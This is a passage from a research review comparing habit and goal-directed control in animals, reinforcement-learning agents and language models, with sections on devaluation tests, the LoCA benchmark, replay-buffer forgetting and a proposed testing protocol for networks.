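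A researcher can detect this learner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices reflect several past trials. Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" learner is harder to detect. It estimates the probability that red is currently the better state, then chooses A if red is probably better and B if blue is. Suppose it starts at 0.5. Ignoring the small chance that the states have just swapped, a reward in red raises the probability to

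(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second reward at red raises the probability to about 0.94. If the next visit to red brings no reward, the probability falls back to 0.8, and the learner still chooses A.

With the best settings, the latent-state learner did about as well as a model-based learner, which earned a reward on 65% of trials, compared with 59% for a simple model-free learner. Akam and colleagues could tell the latent-state and model-based learners apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each learner, whereas people usually complete about 200. With so few trials, people also have little time to learn rules like the latent-state learner's, and experimenters usually explain the task to them beforehand. Heavily trained animals have more opportunity to learn such rules.

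A rat in an ordinary devaluation experiment has little chance to learn such a rule, because a food loses its value only once or twice and the rat earns nothing during the test. But an artificial agent may go through thousands of changes in value during training and receive feedback after each one.

### Current value as an input

Suppose an artificial agent directly receives the current values of three foods before each choice. It can press a left lever for pellets, press a right lever for sucrose, pull a chain for grain, or do nothing. During training, pellets are worth 10 or 0, sucrose is worth 8 or 0, and grain is always worth 5. The agent learns the best action for each of these four combinations of values.

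| Pellets | Sucrose | Stored action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Press left |
| 0 | 8 | Press right |
| 10 | 0 | Press left |
| 0 | 0 | Pull chain |

If a researcher devalues the pellets, the agent immediately switches from the left lever to the right one. It passes the devaluation test without receiving any feedback during it, even though its table does not record which action earns which food.

If the researcher makes all three foods worthless, the agent should do nothing, but it follows the last row and pulls the chain for grain. Grain had the same value throughout training, so the agent never learned to take that value into account. The researcher would miss this failure if they devalued only the grain, because pressing left for pellets would still be the best choice.

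A similar problem appears if the researcher swaps the levers' outcomes, so that the right lever earns pellets and the left one earns sucrose. The agent practises with this arrangement while all the foods are valuable, which is the situation in the first row, and learns to press right. When the researcher then devalues the pellets, the agent follows the second row, which it learned before the swap, and presses right for worthless pellets. A model-based learner that had discovered the swap would press left for sucrose.

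Unlike a table, a neural network might learn to treat all three food values in the same way and apply this to grain the first time grain loses its value. How far a network generalizes has to be tested. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach signalled goals on a grid, then signalled locations that had not been goals before and measured how many trials the agents took to find a shortest path to them. Agents whose training favoured simpler behaviour learned faster than ordinary ones, but after training on familiar goals, both kinds still had more to learn to reach new ones.

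### What model-free training can produce

We can't tell how an agent now makes choices just from knowing that it learned by model-free reinforcement. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on a two-step task. The network had 48 memory units, and its inputs included its last action and last reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's connections over 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The researchers then froze the connections and tested the network on 300 more episodes.

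The frozen network still adapted when a different state became the more rewarding one, and its choices had the pattern that researchers usually attribute to model-based learning. The original algorithm could not have caused this adaptation, because it was no longer changing the connections. Training had produced a second way of learning, which worked through the network's activity. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, a similar network performed at chance when it did not receive its last reward as an input.

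But the network may not have been planning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* suggests that it may have worked like a model-free learner with a suitable description of its situation, as in Akam and colleagues' simulations. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, found evidence for this in similar networks. Model-based and latent-state learners both fitted the networks' choices well overall, but only the latent-state learner's trial-by-trial predictions matched them. With further training, the networks came to resemble the latent-state learner more. In Wang and colleagues' task, the chance of reaching each state from each option never changed, so their network did not need to represent these links separately.

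Another network trained without a model does seem to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do.

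They first looked for plans in the agent's internal activity. For each square on the grid, they trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether the agent would step onto the square later, and from which direction. Other classifiers predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both kinds did much better than classifiers given only the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

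Information about future moves might not affect the agent's choices, so Bush and colleagues also tested this by altering it. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity so that it represented starting on the long route and never using the short one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. After random changes of similar size, the agent took the long route in 28% to 34% of cases and pushed a box along it in 4% to 32%.

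The plans also improved when the agent had extra time before acting. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five moves at the start while its network kept running, and the network's activity came to predict the agent's later behaviour more accurately. The agent started solving more puzzles when given extra time at about the same stage of training as these plans became clear in the network's activity.

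The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the agent appeared to drop a blocked route or send a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and another kind of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment. They did not test whether the agent would stop pushing boxes onto targets if doing so became worthless. An agent that plans how to reach an outcome might keep pursuing it after it loses its value.

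Reward training reinforces whatever improves an agent's choices, and several internal mechanisms can produce the same choices. If a network has enough memory and time to compute, one of these mechanisms may be planning. Planning can also produce an agent that does not plan. For example, a programmer could use a search program to fill in a table of moves for noughts and crosses, then delete the program. A player that used the table would only be looking up moves.

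### Does a successor representation count?

A learner with a successor representation is a harder case because, unlike the lookup table, it can adjust the first time an outcome is devalued. It can do this because it stores how often it expects to visit each state separately from the rewards.

One argument for calling this goal-directed is that the learner meets both of Mannella and colleagues' requirements: it anticipates the outcomes of its actions and chooses between them by their current value. Planning step by step is only one way to anticipate an outcome. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as "a compilation of the transition matrix", meaning that it summarizes what the learner knows about where each state leads. People also rely on such summaries. Someone who knows that a train goes to the airport can take it to catch a flight without thinking through every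 station.

The argument against calling this learner goal-directed is that it has discarded the individual steps, so it needs replay or further experience to adjust to a change later in the path. It has learned that an outcome usually follows, given its past behaviour, but not how its action brings the outcome about. Heyes and Dickinson required a belief that the action causes the outcome, and an expectation based on past behaviour is at best a limited version of that belief.

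This objection matters less in the standard lever experiment. If food comes immediately after a press, there are no intermediate steps to discard, and a learner that stores what follows each action has as much information about the lever as a full model would. Calling such a press goal-directed is reasonable. In a longer task, passing a devaluation test shows that the agent acts on the outcome's current value, but not that it could find another way to reach the outcome. Akam and colleagues make a similar point about the latent-state learner, whose estimate of the better state is a kind of world model. They suggest treating model-free and model-based learning as the ends of a spectrum.

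### Tests that are harder to pass without a goal

Adjusting to devaluation is better evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal if other mechanisms are unlikely to produce the same response. Suppose that 90% of goal-directed agents and 90% of agents with stored rules adjust to a familiar devaluation. Adjusting then doesn't favour either explanation. If only 30% of agents with stored rules adjust to a new devaluation, but 90% of goal-directed agents still do, adjusting is three times as probable for a goal-directed agent as for one with stored rules.

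The simplest improvement is to devalue an outcome whose value has never changed before. Even if the agent has learned a general rule, such as avoiding anything that leads to a worthless outcome, it can apply the rule to this outcome only if it knows which of its actions leads to it. Much of the test's purpose is to establish whether the agent has that knowledge.

Researchers can also teach the agent new pairings of actions and outcomes while all the outcomes are still valuable, before devaluing one. An agent that has only learned what to do when pellets are worthless will follow its old rule. If the actions are two directions of movement of the same pole or joystick, a loss of interest in the object cannot explain why the agent favors one direction.

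Contingency degradation can then test the agent's beliefs, since free pellets make pressing less useful even if the lever still reminds a rat of pellets. For the two-step task, Akam and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing which option usually leads to which state, which would make each of the four rules in the reward-as-cue table wrong about half the time. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a later version of Moskovitz and colleagues' paper, simulates a task with such reversals, each signalled by a cue. But if the same two arrangements keep returning, a learner can treat the cue as part of the situation and manage with eight rules instead of four. A new arrangement is therefore a stronger test than a familiar reversal.

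The table below shows how four simple learners should respond to these tests. In the last column, the agent discovers a change several steps after its first choice, without going back to the start, and has no time for replay.

| What controls the action | Familiar devaluation | First devaluation of an outcome | Devaluation after levers swap | Devaluation with one pole | Change later in the path |
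|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How attractive the lever is | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stored rules for familiar values | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes, if the rules cover it | Fails |
| Successor representation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Full model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Akam and colleagues recommend recording brain activity when choices alone cannot distinguish planning from a latent-state strategy. In an artificial network, researchers can also change the activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. Akam and colleagues also suggest limiting practice so that the agent has less time to learn rules specific to the task, although this leaves researchers with less data. Repeated devaluation tests raise the same concern. If an agent receives feedback after each test, later changes to the same outcome are no longer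 new to it, so researchers need to keep some outcomes unchanged until the final test.

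## How can an outcome be devalued for a trained neural network?

An experimenter can devalue sucrose for a rat by pairing it with illness, which changes the rat. A trained neural network often has no comparable state for an experimenter to change. Engineers normally fix a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, when training ends. After that, its actions depend only on its inputs and memory, which often contain no information about what an outcome is worth.

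Suppose a network has learned to steer a character through a maze to a coin worth 10 points. A researcher edits the game so that the coin is worth nothing, then runs the network again. The network receives the same pictures as before, so it takes the same actions and collects the coin. It would do this whether it had stored a move for every position or planned a route to the coin at every step. Even the Sokoban agent, which seems to plan, would keep pushing boxes onto targets if a researcher changed only the scoring. Any network with fixed weights and no information about the new value must fail this test, so failing it is not evidence of habit.

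Balleine and Dickinson's thirsty rats kept pressing for sucrose that had made them ill because they had not yet tasted it again. Similarly, a researcher has to teach the agent the outcome's new value before testing it.

### Three ways to change the value

One way to devalue an outcome, such as a coin, is to resume training but start every episode beside it. The network then learns that the coin is worthless without practising the earlier part of the route, much as a rat drinks sucrose and becomes ill while the lever is out of the chamber. The effects of this training are hard to confine to states near the coin because a network uses the same weights in every state, whereas a learner that uses a table stores a separate number for each. The training could make the network steer badly everywhere, and the researcher might mistake this for an effect of devaluing the coin. It could also erase what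 the network had learned about other outcomes.

Another way to devalue an outcome is to directly change the part of the agent that represents value. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced as a generalization of the successor representation, make this possible in deep networks. The network predicts how much of a few features, such as pellets or sucrose, will follow an action, instead of predicting visits to every state. A separate reward vector records the value of each feature. If the researcher sets the value of pellets to zero, the agent's choices can change immediately, as they do for a learner with a successor representation.

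Such a change in behaviour would show that the network has learned which action leads to pellets. It would be weaker evidence about whether training gave the agent a goal, because engineers designed the network to keep value separate from prediction. Editing the reward vector also means that the agent does not have to discover that an outcome has become worthless. The learners that Sargent and colleagues simulated discovered this themselves, and a single visit to the empty goal reduced its stored reward to zero. But in the hardest of the three grids, the learners that could not choose to repeat an action several times did not, on average, find the best route in 10,000 episodes. An agent that has to discover a change may therefore fail simply because it explores badly.

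Some agents receive a goal as an input, such as a picture of the place they should reach. Changing the picture is easy, but it works only if the network learned to use that input by training with varied goals. If the picture showed the same coin throughout training, the network could have earned full reward without using the picture.

A recurrent network that receives its last reward as an input can adjust its behavior without changing its weights, as Wang and colleagues' network did in the two-step task. To devalue the coin for such an agent, a researcher could place the agent beside the coin, let it collect the coin for zero reward, and return it to the start with its memory intact. Many programs clear a network's memory at the start of each episode, which would also erase the devaluation. The method assumes that rewards changed during training, because otherwise the network probably would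 not have learned to respond to such changes. An ordinary extinction test is unsuitable because a reward of zero during the test would give the network new information about the coin. The researcher can avoid this by ending each run once the agent has committed to a route.

### Two goals and a one-way passage

The best-studied devaluation experiments on deep networks confine training to part of the environment. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, based on tests for model-based behaviour in people and animals. The agent moves in a space with two goals on opposite sides. A one-way passage surrounds goal 1, so an agent that starts inside it can never reach the rest of the space.

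| Phase | Where the agent starts | Reward at goal 1 | Reward at goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: training | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2: exposure | Only near goal 1 | 1 | 2, but out of reach |
| 3: retraining | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |

After phase 1, a good agent heads for goal 1 from almost everywhere. After phase 2, it should head for goal 2, although it has not been near goal 2 or on any route to it since the reward changed. The agent gets no explicit signal of the change. Researchers stop all learning during test runs, which serves the same purpose as testing rats in extinction.

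Van Seijen and colleagues tested agents during phase 3, starting them roughly halfway between the goals and recording the fraction f of runs that reached goal 2 in time. They then calculated how much retraining each agent needed:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × training steps between tests

An agent tested every 1,000 steps might reach goal 2 in none of its runs at the first test, half at the second and all at the third. Its regret would then be 1,000 + 500 + 0 = 1,500, compared with zero for an ideal planner.

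They applied the test to MuZero, a system that plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games, using a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill. Goal 1 was the top of the hill, and goal 2 was the bottom, with the cart almost still. At its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free learner. At other settings that solved the task, its regret was as high as 6,120. MuZero had learned something in the first two phases that helped it adjust, but it still needed new experience outside the passage. Without the first two phases, it had a higher regret than Sarsa at those same settings (15,210 against 12,550), so its advantage did not come from learning faster in general.

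Van Seijen and colleagues also tried PlaNet, another system that plans with a learned model, but it never learned this task. Reaching a goal took 80 to 120 steps, far more than in the tasks where PlaNet had succeeded. A devaluation test requires an agent that has learned to earn the outcome, so PlaNet could not be given one.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected that the regret score depends on retraining in phase 3, when almost any learner can improve. They instead tested agents during phase 2, starting them at points across the whole space, and compared their average reward with that of the best possible behaviour. An agent passed if its reward was close to the best in both phase 1 and phase 2. They drew no conclusion about agents that did badly in phase 1.

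Their main task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target and keep it there. The agent sees only a small image of the scene. This time PlaNet learned the task, as did DreamerV2, which trains its policy on imaginary experience generated by its learned model. Both did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2. The results show that an agent can plan with a learned model and still fail a devaluation test, but MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, and current systems may perform differently.

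### What a failure on this test means

LoCA is harder than the standard lever test, which a rat passes by pressing less, because a LoCA agent must also find its way to the other goal. By the end of phase 1, the agent almost always heads for goal 1. A model that predicts several steps ahead, assuming the agent behaves as usual, will then predict that the agent turns back towards goal 1 even after a first step towards goal 2. The successor representation fails policy revaluation for the same reason.

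Van Seijen and colleagues measured this effect in simple tabular learners. The learners' regrets, in thousands of steps, with and without the first two phases were as follows.

| Steps predicted by the model | Regret without phases 1 and 2 | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Predicting further ahead helped a learner that started from scratch, but it removed the benefit of earlier training. This may partly explain MuZero's result, since MuZero also relies on estimates that depend on its past behaviour.

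The average reward can also fail to show what an agent does. In a grid version of the task, Wan and colleagues found that Sarsa earned more in phase 2 than two model-based learners that had failed. Sarsa kept pursuing the devalued outcome, going to goal 1 and collecting its reward of 1. The other two largely stopped pursuing it, but they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Researchers should therefore record where an agent goes as well as how much it earns.

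### Old data and forgetting

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn their models from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the training program draws random samples. A large buffer still contains many visits to goal 1 from phase 1, when the reward was 4, so the network trains on a mixture of old and new rewards and predicts a value between them. If the researchers empty the buffer when the reward changes, the network trains only on what happens near goal 1. It learns the new reward there but loses its predictions for everywhere else, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wan and colleagues tried both keeping the old data and emptying the buffer, and neither agent adjusted in either case.

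In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) mapped the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted at the end of phase 2. With a large replay buffer, it predicted about 2.5 for goal 1, although the true reward was now 1. With a small buffer, it predicted about 1 for goal 1 but had forgotten the reward at goal 2.

Goal 2 gives a reward of 2, so an agent that estimates goal 1's reward at 2.5 should still prefer goal 1, even if it knows the correct reward for goal 2. It is like a rat that keeps pressing the lever because the experimenter failed to devalue the food. An agent that has forgotten goal 2 is more like a rat that dislikes the pellets but no longer remembers where to find sucrose. Neither failure shows that the agent was acting from habit.

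Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed the problem by changing which memories the buffer discards. When an ordinary buffer is full, it drops its oldest sample, whereas theirs drops the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood as the new one. New visits to goal 1 therefore replace old visits to goal 1 without removing memories of goal 2. A separate network identifies neighbouring states by learning, from random exploration, to give similar codes to states one action apart. With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best possible reward in phase 2. So did a deep version of Dyna on Mountain Car, with about 30,000 stored samples instead of 4.5 million.

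Whether an agent appears to have adapted can depend on when it is tested. On a small grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers also came close to the best reward early in phase 2, when new samples of goal 1 outnumbered the old ones and the buffers still held samples of goal 2. The agents then got worse as the samples of goal 2 disappeared.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that divides the space into regions by reward. In these tasks, this produces one region for each goal and one for everything else. Each region has its own output for predicting reward. When an unexpected reward appears, the agent discards the old samples from that region and retrains only that region's output. PlaNet and Dreamer adjusted faster with this change than with the neighbourhood buffer, while the ordinary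 versions again failed to adjust. The results were similar when the rewards were noisy and when the area around goal 1 became slippery in phase 2.

Both repairs suit this test particularly well. Dividing a space by reward is easy when only two places give any reward, but few environments are so simple. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also point out that an agent needs only about 25 actions to reach a target in Reacher, so longer tasks may need better planning as well as a better memory. Still, changing how the agents stored and updated what they had learned was enough to make them pass, which is good evidence about why the original agents failed.

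### Agents built with both kinds of control

Longer training can make rats less sensitive to devaluation, but none of these experiments tested whether it does the same to a network. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, using an agent they had designed to have both habits and goals. The agent is a simulated robot that sees a T-shaped maze through a camera and chooses its movements through a small set of numbers that the researchers call its intention. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot has seen. The robot finds the goal-directed intention by searching for one that it predicts will lead to a goal image. It then acts on an average of the two, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, so the more certain one counts for more.

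Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the habitual intention and 0.25 for the goal-directed one. The weights are then 4 and 16, so habit contributes 20% of the average. If practice reduces the habitual intention's standard deviation to 0.2, its weight rises to 25 and habit contributes 61%.

Han and colleagues trained robots in a maze where the left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit gave 500. They trained 50 robots for each of four durations: 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps. They then reduced the left exit's reward to zero, changed the goal image from the left exit to the right one, and examined the first two trials after the change. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly shifted to the right exit. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted much less, and their habitual intentions had more influence. Some robots approached the left exit first and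 then turned round.

This resembles the overtraining effect, but part of it follows from the design. Han and colleagues built in the assumption that the more certain intention has more influence, but training determined how quickly the habitual intention became certain. They also supplied the new goal image themselves, so the experiment shows how strongly a habit resists a new goal, but not whether a robot would work out for itself that its old goal had become worthless.

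When the robots kept learning after the change, those with longer training took longer to recover, and habit was only part of the cause. Their habitual intentions became less certain after the change and had less influence than those of robots with shorter training, but their goal-directed systems also needed time to readjust. A researcher who measured only recovery time could therefore mistake slow relearning in the goal-directed system for a strong habit.

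In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version of the model to train robots in a task where both exits gave the same reward, and the robots learned to use either. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the robots goals they had never had, such as seeing as much red as possible or avoiding blue. The robots succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials across five such goals. Avoiding a colour is close to devaluation, since the robot has to use its predictions to keep away from something. But the robots had never been trained to seek that colour, so the test does not show that they could give up an outcome they had been trained to obtain.

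Moskovitz and colleagues also combined two networks in one agent, but neither has a built-in role as the habit system. Both have the same structure and inputs. Training maximizes

reward − λ × (complexity of network A + difference between A and B)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Network B chooses the actions. The penalty keeps A simple and B's choices close to A's, so A comes to store whatever the agent does most often.

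In one simulation, the agent learned to go to whichever of two goals a signal indicated, and the signal indicated one goal more often than the other. The complete agent followed the signal, but when Moskovitz and colleagues disabled network B, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. Network A had received the signal throughout training but had learned not to use it, so part of an agent can ignore its goal input.

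In another simulation, the agent pressed a lever for reward, and then the reward stopped depending on pressing. The longer the agent had trained, the longer it kept pressing. Disabling network A weakened this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. This simulation tested contingency degradation, not devaluation, and the agent adjusted by learning from further experience with the lever. The result shows that practice can make a network slower to change, but not whether the network represented the reward.

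*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* describes a more recent agent, based on a language model, whose habits do not come from practice. The language model assigns each simulated person some of 571 everyday habits taken from earlier studies, each with a strength from 0 to 1. The agent scores an action by a weighted sum of its estimated value for the current goal and its habit strength, and stress shifts the weight towards habit. Suppose a habit of strength 0.9 no longer serves the goal, and another action serves it perfectly but has no habit strength. With weights of 0.8 for goals and 0.2 for habits, the habit scores 0.18 and the other action 0.8. Under stress, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 0.54 and 0.4, so the agent chooses the habit. A devaluation test on this agent would mostly recover numbers that its designers supplied.

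### A protocol for networks

Researchers can copy a trained network exactly, which they cannot do with a rat. The following procedure uses such copies to separate a change in value from the other effects of further training.

1. Train the agent with at least two outcomes that it can reach by different routes. Check that it can reach each one from the places where the test will start, and save the agent at several points in training.

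2. Make identical copies, including the weights, memory, replay buffer and settings of the training program. Devalue outcome A for one copy and outcome B for another. Give a third copy the same experience with A at its original value, and leave a fourth alone.

3. Change the value without letting the agent practise the actions that the test will measure. If this requires training, start every episode close to the outcome and give the first three copies the same number of updates. If the agent has a reward vector or goal input, change only the part that concerns the outcome. If it learns through its memory, do not clear the memory before the test.

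4. Check that each copy has learned the new value and still knows the old ones. Where the agent predicts rewards, read its predictions for both outcomes. Otherwise, place it within easy reach of both and see which it takes. Use spare copies for this check so that it cannot affect the main test. If the devalued outcome still looks attractive, or the agent has forgotten the alternative, repeat step 3 with a better method before drawing any conclusion about habit.

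5. Fix the weights and test every copy from the same distant starting points, with the same random numbers. End each run before the agent receives the outcome. Record which outcome it heads for, and count runs in which it heads for neither separately.

6. Compare the copies with one another. Suppose the copy with A devalued heads for A in 30 of 100 runs, the copy that had A at its original value does so in 90, and the copy with B devalued does so in 92. The extra training did little by itself, and the fall is specific to A. If the copy with B devalued had also fallen to 35, the likely cause would be general disruption.

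7. Repeat the test after different amounts of exposure to the new value, with and without time for replay. Then repeat it with copies saved earlier in training. Evidence for a habit is stronger if the agent passes early in training and fails later, even though both versions pass the checks in step 4.

8. Repeat the whole procedure with separately trained networks. A thousand runs of one network can measure that network's behaviour precisely, but they are still evidence about a single subject.

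## Do language models adjust when an outcome changes value?

A researcher can devalue an outcome for a language model with one sentence, much as experimenters told people that gold bars now cost them money. A language model's reply depends on its weights, which are set during training, and on its prompt, the text it has just read. How hard it is for the model to adjust depends on which of these holds its knowledge of the outcome. If the prompt explains what each action earns and then announces that one outcome is worthless, the model only has to combine the two statements. If the model learned during training what its actions earn, it has to combine the announcement with knowledge stored in its weights. A rat in a devaluation experiment also has to rely on what it learned in training, because nothing in the chamber shows what the lever used to earn.

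### When the prompt describes everything

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and several other models of the time a text version of the two-path experiment that Momennejad's group ran with people (*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*). The text describes a building with six rooms. From the lobby, room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50.

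In the reward revaluation, the prompt then places the model in room 3 and lets it find $100 in room 5, while the chest in room 6 stays the same. In the transition revaluation, the doors change, so room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. In both cases, the model should now choose room 1 from the lobby.

Momennejad and colleagues also used larger layouts and versions with people or objects instead of rooms. They gave each prompt to the OpenAI models 30 times at each of three randomness settings. The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were as follows.

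| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route before any change | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 |

These scores are poor, since a random choice between rooms 1 and 2 would be right half the time. But GPT-4 did no better before anything had changed, so its scores for reward and transition revaluation don't show that it had trouble adjusting to a change. It did much worse only on policy revaluation. The layout of the rooms affected the scores most, which makes the averages for different tasks hard to compare. In one of the larger layouts, at the least random setting, GPT-4 failed in all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a room in a neighbouring cluster. It sometimes invented doors or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models could not plan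 without help, and that they did better in small buildings because the prompt had spelled out every complete route.

GPT-4's scores from 2023 are weak evidence about current systems, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of these prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. However, in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested how 11 models combine separate statements in a prompt. They gave the models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text did not state. Most models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. These models could still do this when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they were not recalling families they had read about.

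Qin and colleagues then tested whether a model works out the indirect relationship as it reads or only when asked. They ran the same model on two prompts. In both, Carol was Beth's daughter, but Beth was Alice's daughter in the first and Alice's mother in the second. They copied the model's internal activity for the second half of the second prompt into its run on the first. If the model had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, the copied activity should have made it answer as if Carol were Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, it should still have called Carol Alice's granddaughter. The models mostly answered as if they had stored separate links. The exceptions were most common with family trees, and Qin and colleagues don't know why.

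A model-based learner stores separate links and combines them on demand, whereas a successor representation stores the combined result. A language model that stores links should therefore adapt to a changed path in the prompt about as easily as to a changed reward. Qin and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they did not change any relationship after stating it.

A model may prefer one outcome to another without acting on that preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, to write pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The two prompts in each pair differed only in what success would bring, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who did not know the consequences then decided which piece was better. The paper reports a "utility-behavior gap", in which a model's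 preferences among outcomes do not become incentives to produce better work. A model that already does its best for every outcome would show the same gap, so the result is weak evidence that outcomes have no influence on the models.

Such tests also can't reveal a habit, because the model has not practised any of the actions in the prompt, and a habit would have to come from training.

### When the knowledge is in the weights

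A network can learn all the information a task requires and still fail to use it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, showed this with networks trained from scratch. In one task, the networks learned many codebooks, each of which assigned codes to 40 symbols. During training, they saw the full codebooks and used them to encode messages, but some symbols from some codebooks never appeared in a message. Afterwards, the networks could reproduce these codebooks, and they could encode the missing symbols when the codebook was in the prompt, but they almost always failed to encode them when it wasn't.

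In devaluation tests, experimenters often ask people what each action earns to check that they know. A language model might correctly answer that pressing left earns silver but fail to retrieve that fact when it has to choose. It would then keep pressing left after silver became worthless, even if it had no habit of pressing left.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of Tolman's experiments. An agent moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects, seeing only a small area around itself. In each maze, it trained on finding 15 of the objects and often passed the other five, but never had to find them. It was then tested on going to one of those five. Agents were much worse at this than at reaching the trained objects from new starting points, whether they had learned from rewards or by copying the best routes. The reward-trained agents had also learned to reconstruct everything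 they saw, so they had not simply ignored the other objects.

The agents were always looking for something else when they passed these objects, like the thirsty rats that ran past food to reach water. Those rats often failed to find the food when they later became hungry, so the agents' failure differs less from animal behavior than it would if the agents had explored the mazes without a goal.

Lampinen and colleagues found that networks did better when their input included a past episode containing the necessary information, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The networks could then encode the missing symbols well. In the mazes, agents reached the untrained objects more often than before but still much less often than the trained ones. The experimenters chose the relevant episode, so the agents did not have to find it. The networks also had to learn how to use such information. Those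 that had not been trained to use a codebook within a single document scored only about 6% on the missing symbols, even when given the right episode.

Large language models may do better, because their training text usually states the same fact in many forms. Lampinen and colleagues found that even networks without retrieval could answer some new questions when strong associations in the training text suggested the answer. They also cite studies in which language models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually with low success rates. Still, a researcher can't assume that a model will use what it learned about an outcome in training just because the prompt says the outcome is now worthless.

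### Can a language model learn without reward?

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim that language models show the same latent learning as Tolman's rats. They had models generate several answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. Ordinary reward training checks the answers and makes the better ones more likely. In the first phase of this experiment, the program treated all the answers as equally good without checking them. It trained the model on all of them, with a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour. In the second phase, the program rewarded correct answers.

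The table shows each model's average score, in percent, on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded phase | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
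| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The resemblance to latent learning is weak. Blodgett's rats did not improve until they found food, whereas the language models improved during the unrewarded phase itself. Once rewards arrived, these models scored only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points higher than models rewarded throughout. These figures also come from the point in training where each model's average was highest, which favours lucky results.

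Training a model on its own answers may only strengthen what it already tends to do. This would raise its score if its usual answers were mostly right, or if it began to present its answers more consistently. More consistent presentation might explain part of the largest gain, from 23% to 64% for Llama 8B on a set of school-level problems. Xiong and colleagues prove that performance should improve without rewards, but the proof assumes that the answers a model has come to favour are better.

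The unrewarded phase has more in common with the theory that habits form through repetition than with latent learning, because the program reinforced whatever the model produced. A closer test of latent learning would let a model explore an environment without a goal, then reward it for reaching something it had already passed.

### A devaluation experiment for a language model

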